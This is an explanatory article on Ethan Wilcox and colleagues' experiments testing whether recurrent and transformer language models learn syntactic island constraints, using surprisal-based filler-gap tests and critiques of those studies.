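# Ethan Gotlieb Wilcox on Island Constraints in Language Models

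## What is a syntactic island, and how can a language model be tested for one?

In linguistics, a syntactic island is a part of a sentence that a question word outside it cannot reach. These two sentences differ in a single word:

- I know what the guide said that the lion devoured __ yesterday.
- I know what the guide said whether the lion devoured __ yesterday.

English speakers accept the sentence with "that" and reject the one with "whether". In both, "what" is the object of "devoured", so the usual object position after the verb is empty. Linguists call the question word or phrase a filler and the empty position a gap. "I know that the lion devoured __ yesterday" is ungrammatical because it has a gap but no filler, and "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday" is ungrammatical because it has a filler but no gap. This two-way link between filler and gap is called the filler-gap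 dependency. It can span any number of clauses, yet even a short clause that begins with "whether" blocks it. Such a clause is called an island because a gap inside it cannot link to a filler outside it.

John Robert Ross introduced the term *island* in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Constraints on Variables in Syntax* (1967), and attributed islands to the grammar. Other linguists attribute them to processing difficulty, the effort of holding a filler in memory through a demanding stretch of a sentence, or to discourse, meaning what the speaker presents as the point and what as background. Liu, Winckel and colleagues (2022), in *Structural, Functional, and Processing Perspectives on Linguistic Island Effects*, suggest that only one class of islands, involving coordination, needs a syntactic or semantic rule. Chaves (2024), in *Island phenomena and related matters*, thinks a mixture of syntactic,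 semantic, pragmatic and processing causes is more plausible than any single constraint. The experiments described here don't depend on which explanation is right, since they test only whether a network's predictions change where speakers' judgements do.

Ethan Gotlieb Wilcox, who ran those experiments as a doctoral student at Harvard, is now an assistant professor of computational linguistics at Georgetown, according to the university's *Ethan Wilcox* page. The first study, *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (Wilcox, Levy and colleagues, 2018), covered the basic dependency and four islands. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (Wilcox, Levy and Futrell, 2019) raised the number of islands to seven and added controls. Both papers test what a program can learn about islands when its only task is to predict words. Linguists care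 about the answer because islands have long been a prime example of grammar that children supposedly could not learn from what they hear.

### The two networks

A language model takes the beginning of a sentence and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The two models in these studies are recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence from left to right, one word at a time. Linzen and Baroni (2020) describe the mechanism in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*. The network converts each word into a list of numbers and keeps another list, the hidden state, which represents all the words so far. At each new word, it uses simple arithmetic to combine the old hidden state with the word's numbers into a new hidden state, from which it computes the next probabilities. It has no access to its earlier states, so "what" can affect a prediction ten words later only if the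 hidden state still holds some information about it after ten updates. Both models are long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which have gates that help preserve such information by controlling how much of the hidden state each word changes.

The weights in this arithmetic start out random. During training, the network receives text such as "the children went outside to", and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the word that actually followed, "play", will get a higher probability next time. Nobody labels fillers or gaps in the training text or marks any sentence as ungrammatical. The underscores in the examples are for human readers, and the researchers left them out of the test sentences.

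Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) built the larger network, which Wilcox's early papers call the Google model, in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*. It has two layers of 8,192 units and 1.04 billion adjustable weights. They trained it on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which, despite its name, contains about 0.8 billion words of news text, with the sentences shuffled. After three weeks of training on 32 graphics processors, it predicted unseen text from the benchmark better than any earlier single model.

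The Gulordava model is far smaller, with two layers of 650 units. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, took 90 million words of English Wikipedia, held out a ninth for checking, and replaced all but the 50,000 most frequent words with a marker for "unknown". Wilcox picked this network because it had already done well on subject-verb agreement, where it has to prefer "is" to "are" after a long singular subject. In English, the best five networks of this design chose the right form in 81% of natural sentences and 74% of meaningless ones, where they could not rely on plausibility.

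In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, a 2021 manuscript published in *Linguistic Inquiry* in 2022, Wilcox, Futrell and Levy assume that a child hears about 11 million words a year. On that assumption, the Gulordava model (which they call GRNN) has had the exposure of an 8-year-old, and the Google model (JRNN) roughly that of an 80-year-old. Transformers, which have no step-by-step hidden state and can draw on all earlier words at once, have since replaced networks of this kind, so the early results show what the technology of 2016 to 2018 could learn.

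### Four sentences and two subtractions

Researchers cannot ask a network of this kind whether a sentence sounds right. They can only read off its probabilities, which they convert into surprisal:

S(word) = −log₂ P(word | all the words before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit, so a word with a probability of one in sixteen has a surprisal of 4 bits. The measure comes from research on human reading, where words with higher surprisal take longer to read.

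Wilcox and his co-authors write each test sentence in four versions, which combine the presence or absence of a filler with the presence or absence of a gap. They then compare the surprisal of the same word, here "yesterday", across all four. They use this design because a sentence that breaks an island and one that does not would differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison of their surprisal. The surprisal values in this table, in bits, are invented for illustration.

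| Version | Example in an ordinary clause | Ordinary clause | Inside an island |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "that", no gap | I know that you insulted your aunt yesterday | 6 | 6 |
| (b) filler, no gap | I know who you insulted your aunt yesterday | 8 | 6.3 |
| (c) "that", gap | I know that you insulted __ yesterday | 12 | 12 |
| (d) filler, gap | I know who you insulted __ yesterday | 10 | 11.9 |

Take the ordinary clause. If the network has learned that fillers require gaps, then a filler should make "yesterday" less predictable when no gap has appeared, so S(b) − S(a) should be positive. Here it is 8 − 6 = 2 bits. If the network has also learned that gaps require fillers, a filler should make "yesterday" more predictable after a gap, so S(d) − S(c) should be negative. Here it is 10 − 12 = −2 bits. Each of these differences is a wh-effect, the change in surprisal when a filler replaces "that".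 Subtracting one from the other gives the wh-licensing interaction:

[S(b) − S(a)] − [S(d) − S(c)] = 2 − (−2) = 4 bits

Four bits is about what Wilcox and colleagues report as typical for simple object gaps like these.

The island column shows hypothetical results for the same four versions of "I know what the guide said whether the lion devoured __ yesterday". The filler has almost no effect here. The wh-effects are 0.3 and −0.1 bits, and the interaction is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4 bits. A model that has learned the island constraint should give a result like this, because the filler should not affect whether a gap appears inside an island.

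The two subtractions remove influences unrelated to the link. A question word is rarer than "that" after "I know", and may make whatever follows a little harder to predict. A missing object is unusual with or without a filler, and a "whether" clause after "said" is strange in itself. Each of these effects cancels out as long as it adds a constant number of bits to the versions it affects. In the invented figures, the grammatical version (d) has a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical version (b), but this is not a problem because the test never compares those two directly.

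The test sentences need verbs that require an object, such as "devour", because a sentence like "I know that the lion ate yesterday" is grammatical without a gap. The question is embedded under "I know ..." because a direct question would need "did" and a different verb form, so the four versions would no longer match. The measurement is taken at "yesterday" rather than "your aunt", the obvious place to look for a problem in (b), because "your aunt" is absent from (c) and (d). Linzen and Baroni also point out that "I know who you insulted your aunt" can still become grammatical if the next word is "with". The 2018 study therefore took two measurements, one just after the gap and one summed from the gap to the end of the clause, to catch effects that build up gradually. The 2019 paper measured only the words after the gap.

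Different pairs of wh-effects can give the same total, such as 2 and −2 or 0 and −4, which both give 4 bits. Wilcox and colleagues therefore later plotted the two effects separately. The effect was generally smaller in sentences without a gap, as one would expect, since the gap for a filler may still come later in the sentence.

### When does a network count as having learned an island?

The strongest evidence would be an interaction of zero inside the island, meaning that the network treats filler and gap there as unrelated. Wilcox and his coauthors use a weaker criterion. They count an island as learned if the interaction is significantly smaller there than in a matching sentence without the island. To test this, they write some 20 to 24 sets of sentences per island, each with different vocabulary, and fit a regression that allows for differences between the sets.

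In 2018, Wilcox and colleagues justified the weaker standard by noting that people do not reach zero either. Speakers do not always reject a gap in an island outright, and in reading experiments their expectation of a gap weakens inside islands but does not always vanish. It would be strange to demand more of a network than of the speakers whose sentences it learned from.

Still, the standard is lenient, and the size of a fall deserves as much attention as the verdict. A fall from 4 bits to 3 would count as learning if it was consistent across the sentence sets, even though three quarters of the link would remain. With about twenty sets per island, a real but modest fall could also fail to reach significance, and the island would be counted as missed.

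In their 2018 paper, Wilcox and colleagues say they aim to find out whether the networks link fillers and gaps at all. They don't claim to measure grammaticality, and they say that sorting sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical would take further assumptions. Probability depends on much besides grammar. In an example they give, the Gulordava model assigns a total surprisal of 59 to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and 70 to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the words in the grammatical sentence are rare.

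Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, have since worked out when probabilities can reveal grammatical knowledge all the same. They treat a sentence as the product of a message, m, that somebody wants to convey, and of a process that either follows the grammar (g = 1) or slips (g = 0). The probability of a string of words s is then a sum over all the ways it could have come about:

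P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

A language model can give a grammatical sentence a lower probability than an ungrammatical one if the grammatical sentence conveys an unlikely message. GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, gives "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. If two strings convey nearly the same message, however, P(m) is nearly the same for both, so the difference in their probabilities comes mostly from the error in one of them. Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported this. Within closely matched pairs, differences in probability correlated with differences in human judgements, while the probabilities of unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily.

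That supports comparing closely matched sentences in general, but it does not apply unchanged to the island tests, because "I know that you insulted your aunt" and "I know who you insulted" are different messages. The four-sentence design has to rely on its second subtraction to account for this difference.

### Did the networks link fillers and gaps in the first place?

A weak link inside an island is informative only if the link is strong elsewhere, so in 2018 Wilcox and colleagues first tested sentences without islands. They wrote 21 sets of sentences with the gap in three positions: subject ("I know who __ showed the presentation to the visitors"), object ("I know what the businessman showed __ to the visitors") and after a preposition ("I know who the businessman showed the presentation to __ yesterday"). Both networks produced a clear interaction in all three positions. The size of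 the interaction just after the gap did not differ reliably between positions. Over the whole clause, the Google model had a stronger link for subject gaps than for the other two, which fits the finding that people read sentences with subject gaps more easily.

Distance made little difference when the authors lengthened the subject of the clause by up to a dozen words, for example from "your friend" to "your new friend from the south of France who only just arrived last week". The added length had no significant effect on the Google model. It affected the Gulordava model only in the measurement just after the gap, by at most a few hundredths of a bit per extra word. Across these tests, 86.4% of the individual measurements were positive, so the link was general but did not appear in every sentence.

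The networks also learned that one filler normally goes with one gap. English allows "I know what __ devoured a mouse at sunrise" and "I know what the lion devoured __ at sunrise", but not "I know what __ devoured __ at sunrise". When the filler had an earlier gap, the interaction at the later gap fell sharply in both networks.

For comparison, the authors built a 5-gram model from the same news text as the Google model. It estimates each word's probability from the four words before it, using counts of short word sequences. Its interaction was exactly zero in the tests of position and distance, because replacing a filler more than four words back with "that" cannot change its predictions. The networks therefore could not have succeeded by memorizing five-word sequences and must have carried some information about the filler forward to the gap.

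The same study then tested four kinds of island and found the link weaker in three of them. A weaker link can have more than one cause, though. Shammur Chowdhury and Roberto Zamparelli argued in the same year that networks like these respond to sentence complexity rather than to islands as such.

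## Do the networks block gaps in particular, or lose track of everything in complex sentences?

An island sentence is usually more complicated than the permitted sentence it is compared with. It may contain a relative clause, or a long subject that delays the main verb. A network that predicts worse in complicated sentences could therefore appear to have learned island constraints when it hasn't. Chowdhury and Zamparelli (2018) concluded in *RNN Simulations of Grammaticality Judgments on Long-distance Dependencies* that this was happening.

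They trained their own LSTM, with two layers of 1,500 units, on about 136 million words, mostly from Wikipedia. When they compared simple questions such as "What should Mary discuss?" with versions that had a superfluous object, such as "What should Mary discuss this topic?", the correct version got the best score 99.1% of the time. They then tested gaps inside subjects and relative clauses, which are both islands. Their score is in effect the total surprisal of the words in the sentence, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2. Lower is better. For each question with a gap, they also scored a matching statement and a yes-no question, such as "Did John see the person that dated Mary?" Neither has a filler or a gap, so neither can violate an island.

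| Question with a gap | Statement | Yes-no question | Question with a gap (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has Tim seen a portrait of __? | 36.40 | 45.81 | 51.26 |
| Who has a portrait of __ scared Tim? | 41.73 | 51.05 | 54.32 |
| Who has Tim seen a portrait that showed __? | 43.95 | 54.35 | 59.11 |
| Who has a portrait that showed __ scared Tim? | 50.57 | 58.54 | 60.76 |

The scores for statements and yes-no questions follow the same order as those for questions with gaps, in the last column, though a fifth type, with a passive verb, disturbs it slightly. The last column would otherwise suggest that the network had learned islands, because the most acceptable question, in the top row, has the best score, and the one in the bottom row, with its gap inside a relative clause inside a subject, has the worst. The differences between columns also count against the island interpretation. Going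 from a yes-no question to a question with a gap adds 5.45 in the top row and only 2.22 in the bottom row, where the gap violates two islands at once. If the network had learned islands, the increase should be larger in the bottom row.

Chowdhury and Zamparelli attribute the pattern to "increasing syntactic complexity, plus position". They suggest that a complicated phrase does more damage early in a sentence because it puts the hidden state into a "wrong" condition that affects every later prediction. To test this, they placed complicated phrases in sentences without islands. The average score was 73.01 when the phrase was the subject, as in "Did the publisher, the journalist and their families meet Mary?", and 66.64 when it was the object.

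In their 2022 paper, Wilcox and colleagues call this "too hasty a conclusion", because it equates the probability of a whole sentence with its grammaticality. A network might have learned islands correctly but also learned something wrong about yes-no questions, and a total score would combine the effects of both. Chowdhury and Zamparelli similarly pointed out that a total does not show where in the sentence the problem occurs, and acknowledged that their measures might be at fault rather than the network. The subtraction above has the same weakness, since the two kinds of question contain different words.

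The objection is fair, but it does not rule out the rival explanation. The four-sentence design cancels any surprisal that complexity adds equally with and without a filler. But if a complicated stretch of words erases the filler from the network's hidden state, the wh-licensing interaction still shrinks, just as it would if the network had learned the island constraint. The 2019 CogSci paper therefore added three controls.

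### Does the link survive extra clauses?

In the simplest control, Wilcox and colleagues put more and more clauses between the filler and the gap. They wrote 23 sets of sentences like "I know who you insulted __ at the party". The longest version added four clauses before "you insulted": "the gardener reported the butler said the hostess believed her aunt suspected". The resulting sentence is grammatical but hard to follow. They also tested "goal" gaps, as in "I know who you delivered a challenge to __ at the party".

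The Google model showed no significant decline at any depth for either kind of gap. In the Gulordava model, the interaction for object gaps was significantly smaller with three or four added clauses than with none. For goal gaps, it was weaker overall and fell with two or more added clauses. Both models still had a significant interaction at every depth. Added clauses alone therefore do not make the networks lose track of the filler, though they can weaken the smaller Gulordava model's ability to track it.

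For the 2022 paper, Wilcox and colleagues wrote 54 new sets, with the gap between two and five clauses deep, and added two transformers, GPT-2 and its much larger successor GPT-3. All four networks still linked filler and gap at every depth, but the link weakened after one further clause in the transformers, two in the Gulordava model and three in the Google model. The Google model had shown no decline in 2019, but 23 sets may have been too few to detect a small one.

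Sentences this deep are rare, at least in speech to children, where the authors found 44 with three layers of embedding and nine with four among about 100,000 sentences. They infer that the networks must have generalized beyond their training data. That is plausible, but the networks were trained on news, Wikipedia and web text, where long sentences are presumably more common.

### Structure or distance?

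An added clause makes a sentence longer without changing the structural relation between filler and gap. The second control changes that relation:

- The fact that the mayor knows who the criminal shot __ shocked the jury.
- The fact that the mayor knows who the criminal shot the teller shocked __.

In the test items, both sentences continued with "during the trial". The first is grammatical and the second is not, because a filler has to stand above its gap in the structure of the sentence. Linguists call this relation c-command. They draw a sentence as a tree, in which words join into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. A filler c-commands a gap if neither contains the other and every phrase that contains the filler also contains the gap. In the first sentence, the smallest phrase around "who" is "who the criminal shot __", which includes the gap. In the second, it is "who the criminal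 shot the teller", which ends before the gap. (C-command is itself an approximation, as the authors acknowledge, but it is good enough for these examples.)

A network could pass all the tests in ordinary clauses by expecting a gap wherever a noun phrase is likely after a filler. That crude rule would predict a link in both sentences here. Wilcox and colleagues wrote 24 sets of sentences and found that, in both models, the interaction was strong in the grammatical sentences and much weaker in the others (p < 0.001).

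However, the gap in the second sentence is also further from the filler. In 2019 the authors answered this objection by citing their earlier finding that adding up to a dozen words made almost no difference. But those words only lengthened a subject, whereas here a whole clause ends between the filler and the gap.

In 2022, Wilcox and colleagues tested this directly with 45 new sets for the hierarchy test, which had the same verb before the gap in both positions. They pooled the results with those from the added-clause test and classed each gap as near or far. In the hierarchy test, the gap inside the filler's own clause was near and the one outside it was far. In the added-clause test, gaps two or three clauses deep were near and those four or five deep were far. If distance were the only cause, the link between filler and gap should weaken about equally from near to far in both tests. It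 weakened more in the hierarchy test for the Google model (p < 0.001), the Gulordava model (p < 0.05) and GPT-2 (p < 0.05).

GPT-3 did not show this difference. Its interaction fell in the hierarchy test, but mostly because of the sentences without a gap, and its predictions after a gap did not follow the rule. Sorting gaps into near and far is coarser than counting words, so length could still have some effect. But distance alone seems unlikely to explain the result for either recurrent network.

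### Can other information get into an island?

Neither of those controls involves an island. The third does, but with a different kind of expectation. After "the actress", a later "her" is more likely than "his". Wilcox and colleagues measured the difference in surprisal between the two pronouns in pairs like these:

- The actress said that they insulted his/her friends.
- The actress said whether they insulted his/her friends.

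Researchers had already run a similar test on people, using sentences in which a pronoun comes before the name, such as "Her manager revealed that the studio notified Judy Dench about the new film". Readers carry the expectation the pronoun creates into islands. The authors put the noun first when they tested the networks, because that order is much more common in text.

They wrote 30 items for each of six islands, half with masculine nouns and half with feminine ones. The seventh, the left-branch island, has no position for a possessive pronoun. Neither model's gender expectation fell significantly inside any of the six. The 2022 tests, with nouns such as "baron" and "baroness", gave the same result for all four networks.

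This rules out the simplest form of the complexity account, in which a network loses all earlier information when it enters an island, but a subtler form remains possible. "Actress" may simply make feminine words more likely for the rest of the sentence, much as "hospital" makes "nurse" more likely, without any structural link between noun and pronoun. Such a general association could easily last longer than the information that one particular phrase still needs a gap. Wilcox and colleagues cite evidence that individual units in a network can track individual dependencies, so a network that tracks gender and fillers in different units could lose one and keep the other.

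Wilcox and his co-authors conceded part of this in a 2022 footnote. "The baroness said they brushed his hair" is grammatical if "his" refers to somebody else, so the contrast is not between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They used it because they could not find a strictly grammatical link between noun and pronoun that reached into all the same positions. They also chose verbs such as "brushed" so that the pronoun would most naturally refer to the subject of the sentence.

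Later work on Norwegian also tests the complexity account. Norwegian allows some gaps inside embedded questions, where English generally does not. In Kobzeva's doctoral thesis, neural models of Norwegian captured this difference, although their handling of filler-gap dependencies was brittle in other respects. A Norwegian embedded question is hardly simpler than an English one, so complexity alone should have weakened the link between filler and gap in both languages.

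In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) studied three small transformers. They first found which part of the internal activity controls whether a network predicts a gap in an ordinary question like "I saw what she got". To find it, they copied activity from a "what" sentence into a matching "that" sentence, or the reverse, and checked whether the prediction changed. They then intervened on the same part in phrases joined by "and". English speakers accept a gap in some of these ("what she looked down and saw") but not in others ("what she hates art and loves"). The intervention worked better in phrases where the network linked filler and gap more strongly. So the networks seem to use one mechanism throughout and block it to varying degrees, even though all the phrases have much the same structure. This is closer to direct evidence of blocking than anything in the 2019 controls.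 But a transformer can access the filler at any time, so the finding cannot show whether a recurrent network still has the filler in its hidden state.

### Does the expectation for a gap return after the island?

One way to find out is to test whether the networks expect a gap after the island. A filler cannot link to a gap inside a relative clause, but it can link to one after the clause, as in "I know who the count that insulted the hostess talked loudly with __". A network that has learned this constraint should stop predicting a gap inside the relative clause and resume afterwards, which it could not do if it had lost the information about "who" inside the clause.

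In *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019) ran this test on the Google and Gulordava models and on a transformer trained on the same news text as the Google model. They tested relative clauses and clauses like "after insulting the hostess", sampling 100 sentences per condition from templates. For sentences without a gap, they measured the wh-effect on the object itself.

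The Google model gave the clearest result. Removing the filler made a gap inside an island only about 1 bit more surprising, but made a permitted gap beyond the island between 2 and 5 bits more surprising. The filler was therefore still in the hidden state while the model was largely ignoring it inside the island. This is difficult to explain if complicated material erases fillers. The result also shows why it matters where surprisal is measured. *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (2019), a related study by Wilcox and four colleagues, measured surprisal only at the words right after the potential gap, because a total for the whole clause would also pick up expectations about what follows the island.

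Wilcox and colleagues also tested whether a gap inside an island uses up the filler. Normally one filler goes with one gap, so in "I know who __ talked very loudly with __" the second gap is unexpected. They compared this with "I know who the old man that insulted __ talked loudly with __", where the first gap is inside a relative clause. In both recurrent networks, the filler helped significantly more at the second gap when the first was inside an island. The transformer showed this only for relative clauses. The "after" sentences are harder to interpret, because English sometimes lets one filler serve two gaps if one of them is in such a clause, as in "I know what the spy burned __ after reading __". Either way, the network must have kept the filler.

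In every network, however, the filler's effect at a gap beyond the island stayed well below its effect in a sentence with no island. The other two networks recovered significantly after relative clauses but not after the "after" clauses. For object positions, only the Google model recovered, and only after relative clauses. Chowdhury and Zamparelli's proposal may therefore be partly right. The networks may suppress the filler's effect inside an island and also lose some information about the filler before they reach the later gap.

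## Which islands did the networks learn, and which did they miss?

In the CogSci paper, Wilcox and colleagues tested seven islands. They reused sentences from their 2018 study for four islands (wh-, adjunct, complex noun phrase and subject islands) and wrote new ones for the other three. They compared each gap inside an island with a gap in a permitted position, such as the object in "I know what the man bought __ at the antique shop". In the table, "fall" means the wh-licensing interaction was significantly smaller inside the island. The p column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the island had no effect.

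| Island | Example of a forbidden gap | Google model | Gulordava model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-island (a "whether" clause) | I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted __ yesterday | Fall (p < 0.001) | Fall (p < 0.001) |
| Adjunct (a clause giving the time or circumstances) | I know what the patron got angry after the librarian placed __ on the wrong shelf | Fall (p < 0.001) | Fall (p < 0.01) |
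| Complex noun phrase (a clause attached to a noun) | I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted __ yesterday | Fall (p < 0.001) | Fall (p < 0.01) |
| Coordination (one of two phrases joined by "and") | I know what the man bought the painting and __ at the antique shop | Fall (p < 0.05), but some link remains | Fall (p < 0.05) |
| Left-branch (a modifier in front of its noun) | I know what color you bought __ car last week | Fall (p < 0.001) | Fall (p < 0.05) |
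| Subject (part of a subject) | I know who the painting that depicted __ fetched a high price | No significant fall | Fall (p < 0.01) |
| Sentential subject (a clause that serves as subject) | I know who for the seniors to defeat __ will be trivial | No significant fall | No significant fall |

The authors count an island as learned if there is a significant fall. By that count, the Google model learned five of the seven islands, and the Gulordava model, a smaller network trained on about a tenth as much text, learned six. Only the Gulordava model learned the subject island.

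The count treats a partial fall the same as a complete one. In coordination, the Google model's interaction fell but stayed significantly above zero, so the model still predicted some gaps there. This is strange because, as Chaves pointed out in *What Don't RNN Language Models Learn About Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2020), linguists have found acceptable exceptions to every island in the table except left-branch islands and this kind of coordination. Wilcox and colleagues name coordination as a case where the models remain strikingly unlike people.

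Some of the tests also cover only part of a constraint. The coordination sentences leave out the whole phrase after "and", but English also forbids a gap inside such a phrase, as in "what the man bought the painting and a book about __". The complex noun phrase sentences all use relative clauses, but, as Chaves notes, the same restriction applies to clauses that state the content of a noun, as in "the claim that Robin stole a book". Passing therefore shows only that a network handles the construction tested.

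### How the comparison changes the verdict

The wh-island result for the Gulordava model depends on which permitted sentence serves as the baseline. In 2018, Wilcox and colleagues used two, in 24 sets of sentences:

- I know what Alex said your friend devoured __ at the party.
- I know what Alex said that your friend devoured __ at the party.

The Google model's interaction was significantly smaller in "whether" clauses than in clauses with or without "that". The Gulordava model's was significantly smaller than in the clause without "that" (p < 0.01), but the comparison with the "that" clause narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold, with p-values of 0.071 just after the gap and 0.052 over the whole clause. Wilcox and his coauthors wrote in their results that the model had learned wh-islands "gradiently", but in the conclusion of the same paper they listed wh-islands among its failures. In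 2019 they compared "whether" clauses only with clauses that lacked "that", and the Gulordava model passed.

The "that" clause is the better baseline because it differs from the "whether" clause in only one word. A clause with neither word is also shorter and has no word marking where it begins. This matters especially for the Gulordava model, whose link between filler and gap, measured over the whole clause, was weaker with "that" than with neither word (p < 0.001). Some of the drop measured in 2019 may therefore come from having any introductory word at all. But a p-value of 0.052 from 24 sets is hardly evidence that the model treats "that" and "whether" alike. The model probably has a wh-island effect, but a smaller one than the 2019 comparison suggests.

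The subject island is a harder case to defend. English allows a gap in a prepositional phrase attached to an object but not in one attached to a subject:

- I know who the family bought the painting by __ last year.
- I know who the painting by __ fetched a high price at auction.

A network that has learned the constraint should weaken the link only in the second sentence. In 2018 the Google model did not weaken it significantly in either sentence, while the Gulordava model did in both (p < 0.05). Wilcox and colleagues concluded that neither model had learned the constraint, because the Google model accepted gaps in prepositional phrases everywhere and the Gulordava model accepted them nowhere. In 2019 they compared the forbidden gap only with a simple subject gap, "I know what __ fetched a high price". Without the object sentence, this comparison can't distinguish a network that has learned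 subject islands from one that disfavors gaps in prepositional phrases generally, so the Gulordava model was counted as having learned the constraint.

Wilcox and colleagues define the subject constraint in terms of prepositional phrases, but their printed example, "the painting that depicted __", contains a relative clause. English forbids that gap whether or not the phrase is a subject, because the gap is also inside a complex noun phrase. A fall there would therefore not show that a network had learned anything about subjects. In 2018, both constructions produced a fall in the Gulordava model and none in the Google model. Whichever kind of sentence produced the 2019 result, it does not establish that the Gulordava model had learned the subject constraint.

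The Google model also benefited from a narrower test in 2019. In 2018 the authors tested relative clauses on both objects and subjects, beginning with either "that" or "which", and found a significant fall in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the Google model with a "that" clause on a subject, and the authors reported this as a failure to learn complex noun phrase islands with "that". The 2019 test used only objects, where the model had always done well.

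If the authors had kept all their 2018 comparisons, the smaller Gulordava model would have scored four of seven instead of six, and the Google model four or five, so the smaller model would have lost its apparent advantage.

The evidence for adjunct islands holds up best under this scrutiny. The 2018 study put the forbidden gap in clauses with "while", "after" and "before", both at the end of the sentence and near the beginning. Wilcox and colleagues lengthened the permitted sentence to match ("the librarian in the dark blue glasses placed __ on the wrong shelf"), so that a longer wait for the gap could not explain a fall. Both networks showed a significant fall for both positions, whether measured just after the gap or over the whole clause.

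### Were the left-branch sentences odd to begin with?

A left-branch island is a modifier that comes before its noun, on the left branch of the noun phrase in a tree diagram. English allows the whole noun phrase to move to the front of a question, but not the modifier alone. The 2019 examples were "I know what color car you bought __ last week", which is grammatical, and "I know what color you bought __ car last week", which is not.

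Chaves objects that "what color car" is ill-formed even when nothing has moved. He argues that if both sentences are bad, the test cannot show whether the networks have learned the island. His judgement of the phrase seems too strict for informal English, where "What color car do you drive?" is an ordinary question. Both networks also showed a strong link between filler and gap in the permitted sentences, so they evidently treated "what color car" as a usable filler. Still, a test of grammar should not depend on a phrase whose grammaticality is disputed.

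For the 2022 paper, Wilcox and colleagues replaced the items with 20 sets built on phrases like "how expensive a car". The permitted sentence became "I know how expensive a car you bought __ last week" and the forbidden one "I know how expensive you bought __ car last week". The link again fell significantly in both recurrent networks and GPT-3, but not in GPT-2 (p = 0.12).

The new phrase is grammatical, but the networks did not show the expected behaviour with it even in the permitted sentences. Inside the island, when the sentence had no gap, the filler made the words at the object position less surprising, although a filler not yet matched with a gap should make them more surprising. The left-branch result therefore held in both recurrent networks when the sentences changed, but neither set of sentences gives a clean test.

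### The retest of 2022

The retest covered all seven islands and included GPT-2 (trained on about 8 billion words) and GPT-3 (about 114 billion). Wilcox and colleagues added sentences for several islands, bringing the total for adjuncts to 54 sets. Where they could, they used the same verb before the permitted gap and the forbidden one, so that a rare verb could not cause the difference. In sentences without a gap, they now measured surprisal at the object itself ("the gazelle"), where a reader waiting for a gap should first notice that something has filled the position.

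They judged the results by two measures. The relative measure, used in the earlier papers, is a significant fall in the wh-licensing interaction. For the absolute measure, they tested the two wh-effects inside the island separately, one for sentences with a gap and one for sentences without. An effect passes if it reverses direction compared with the permitted sentence, or if its 95% confidence interval includes zero, meaning that the data are compatible with the filler having no effect.

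A partial fall can pass the relative measure but will fail the absolute one if the remaining effects are clearly different from zero. However, a 5-gram model would pass the absolute measure without having learned any island, because it shows no link even in the permitted sentence. A network can also pass the absolute measure merely because its results vary so much between sentences that the confidence interval includes zero. A convincing result needs a strong link in the permitted sentence and none in the island, so a network should pass both measures.

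On the relative measure, the four networks passed 28 of 32 tests, or 88%. Each network took eight tests, presumably because complex noun phrases came in two versions, with "that" and with "which". The networks also showed no fall in eight comparisons between permitted positions, where none should occur, so the measure does not simply respond to any change in the position of the gap. On the absolute measure, which counts each test twice, the networks passed 42 of 64. The Google model passed 12 of its 16, the Gulordava model 11, GPT-2 10 and GPT-3 9. The two transformers therefore did slightly worse than the recurrent networks, despite being trained on far more text.

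The accepted manuscript is inconsistent about which networks passed every relative test. In its island-by-island results, the Gulordava model fails on subject and sentential subject islands, and GPT-2 fails on left-branch and sentential subject islands, so the Google model and GPT-3 have perfect scores. The summary that follows lists perfect scores for the Google model and GPT-2, and six of eight for GPT-3. Both versions add up to 28 passes. The individual results are more likely to be right, since they include a p-value of 0.12 for GPT-2's failure on left-branch islands.

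Coordination changed the most. In 2019 it had only just reached significance in both recurrent networks, but now it produced the largest effects of any island, with p < 0.001 in all four networks. The wh-effects inside the island were indistinguishable from zero in all four, so the link that the Google model had kept in 2019 was gone. Wilcox and his co-authors had added words to the permitted sentences to make the distance between filler and gap similar. In the permitted sentences without a gap, they had summed the surprisal over a whole joined phrase, such as "the painting and the chair". A total over five words can produce a larger wh-effect than a total over fewer words, which may explain part of the increase but would not explain why the effects inside the island dropped to zero.

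This time the authors also tested a gap before "and", as in "I know what the man bought __ and the painting at the antique shop". They did not expect a fall there, because at that point the sentence can still turn out to be grammatical, as in "I know what the man bought __ and the painting later depicted __". A network that predicts one word at a time need not rule out the first gap. It can detect the violation only when the gap comes after "and", where the 2019 test had also placed it.

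On subject islands, the results for the two recurrent networks reversed. With sentences like "I know who the painting by __ fetched a high price", the Google model now showed a significant fall in the wh-effect (p < 0.05) and the Gulordava model did not. Wilcox and colleagues explain that the Gulordava model's wh-effect was already weak in the permitted sentences, leaving little room for a fall. On the absolute measure, the Gulordava model did better. It was the only one of the four whose wh-effect at a gap inside the subject was indistinguishable from zero. The Google model's wh-effect was weaker there than in the permitted sentence but still present. The island comparison again lacked prepositional phrases attached to objects, so the 2018 reason for calling both models failures still applies. None of the three studies gives good evidence that either network learned this island.

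Sentential subjects remained the weakest result. The Google model and GPT-3 now showed a fall (p < 0.05), but in all four networks both wh-effects inside the island were still clearly different from zero. Wilcox and his co-authors suggest that their choice of sentences may partly explain this. Linguists usually illustrate this island with "that", as in "I know who that the count will duel __ surprised us". In the four-sentence design, the versions without a filler would then contain the confusing sequence "that that", so the team used "for the seniors to defeat __" instead, which speakers may find less bad.

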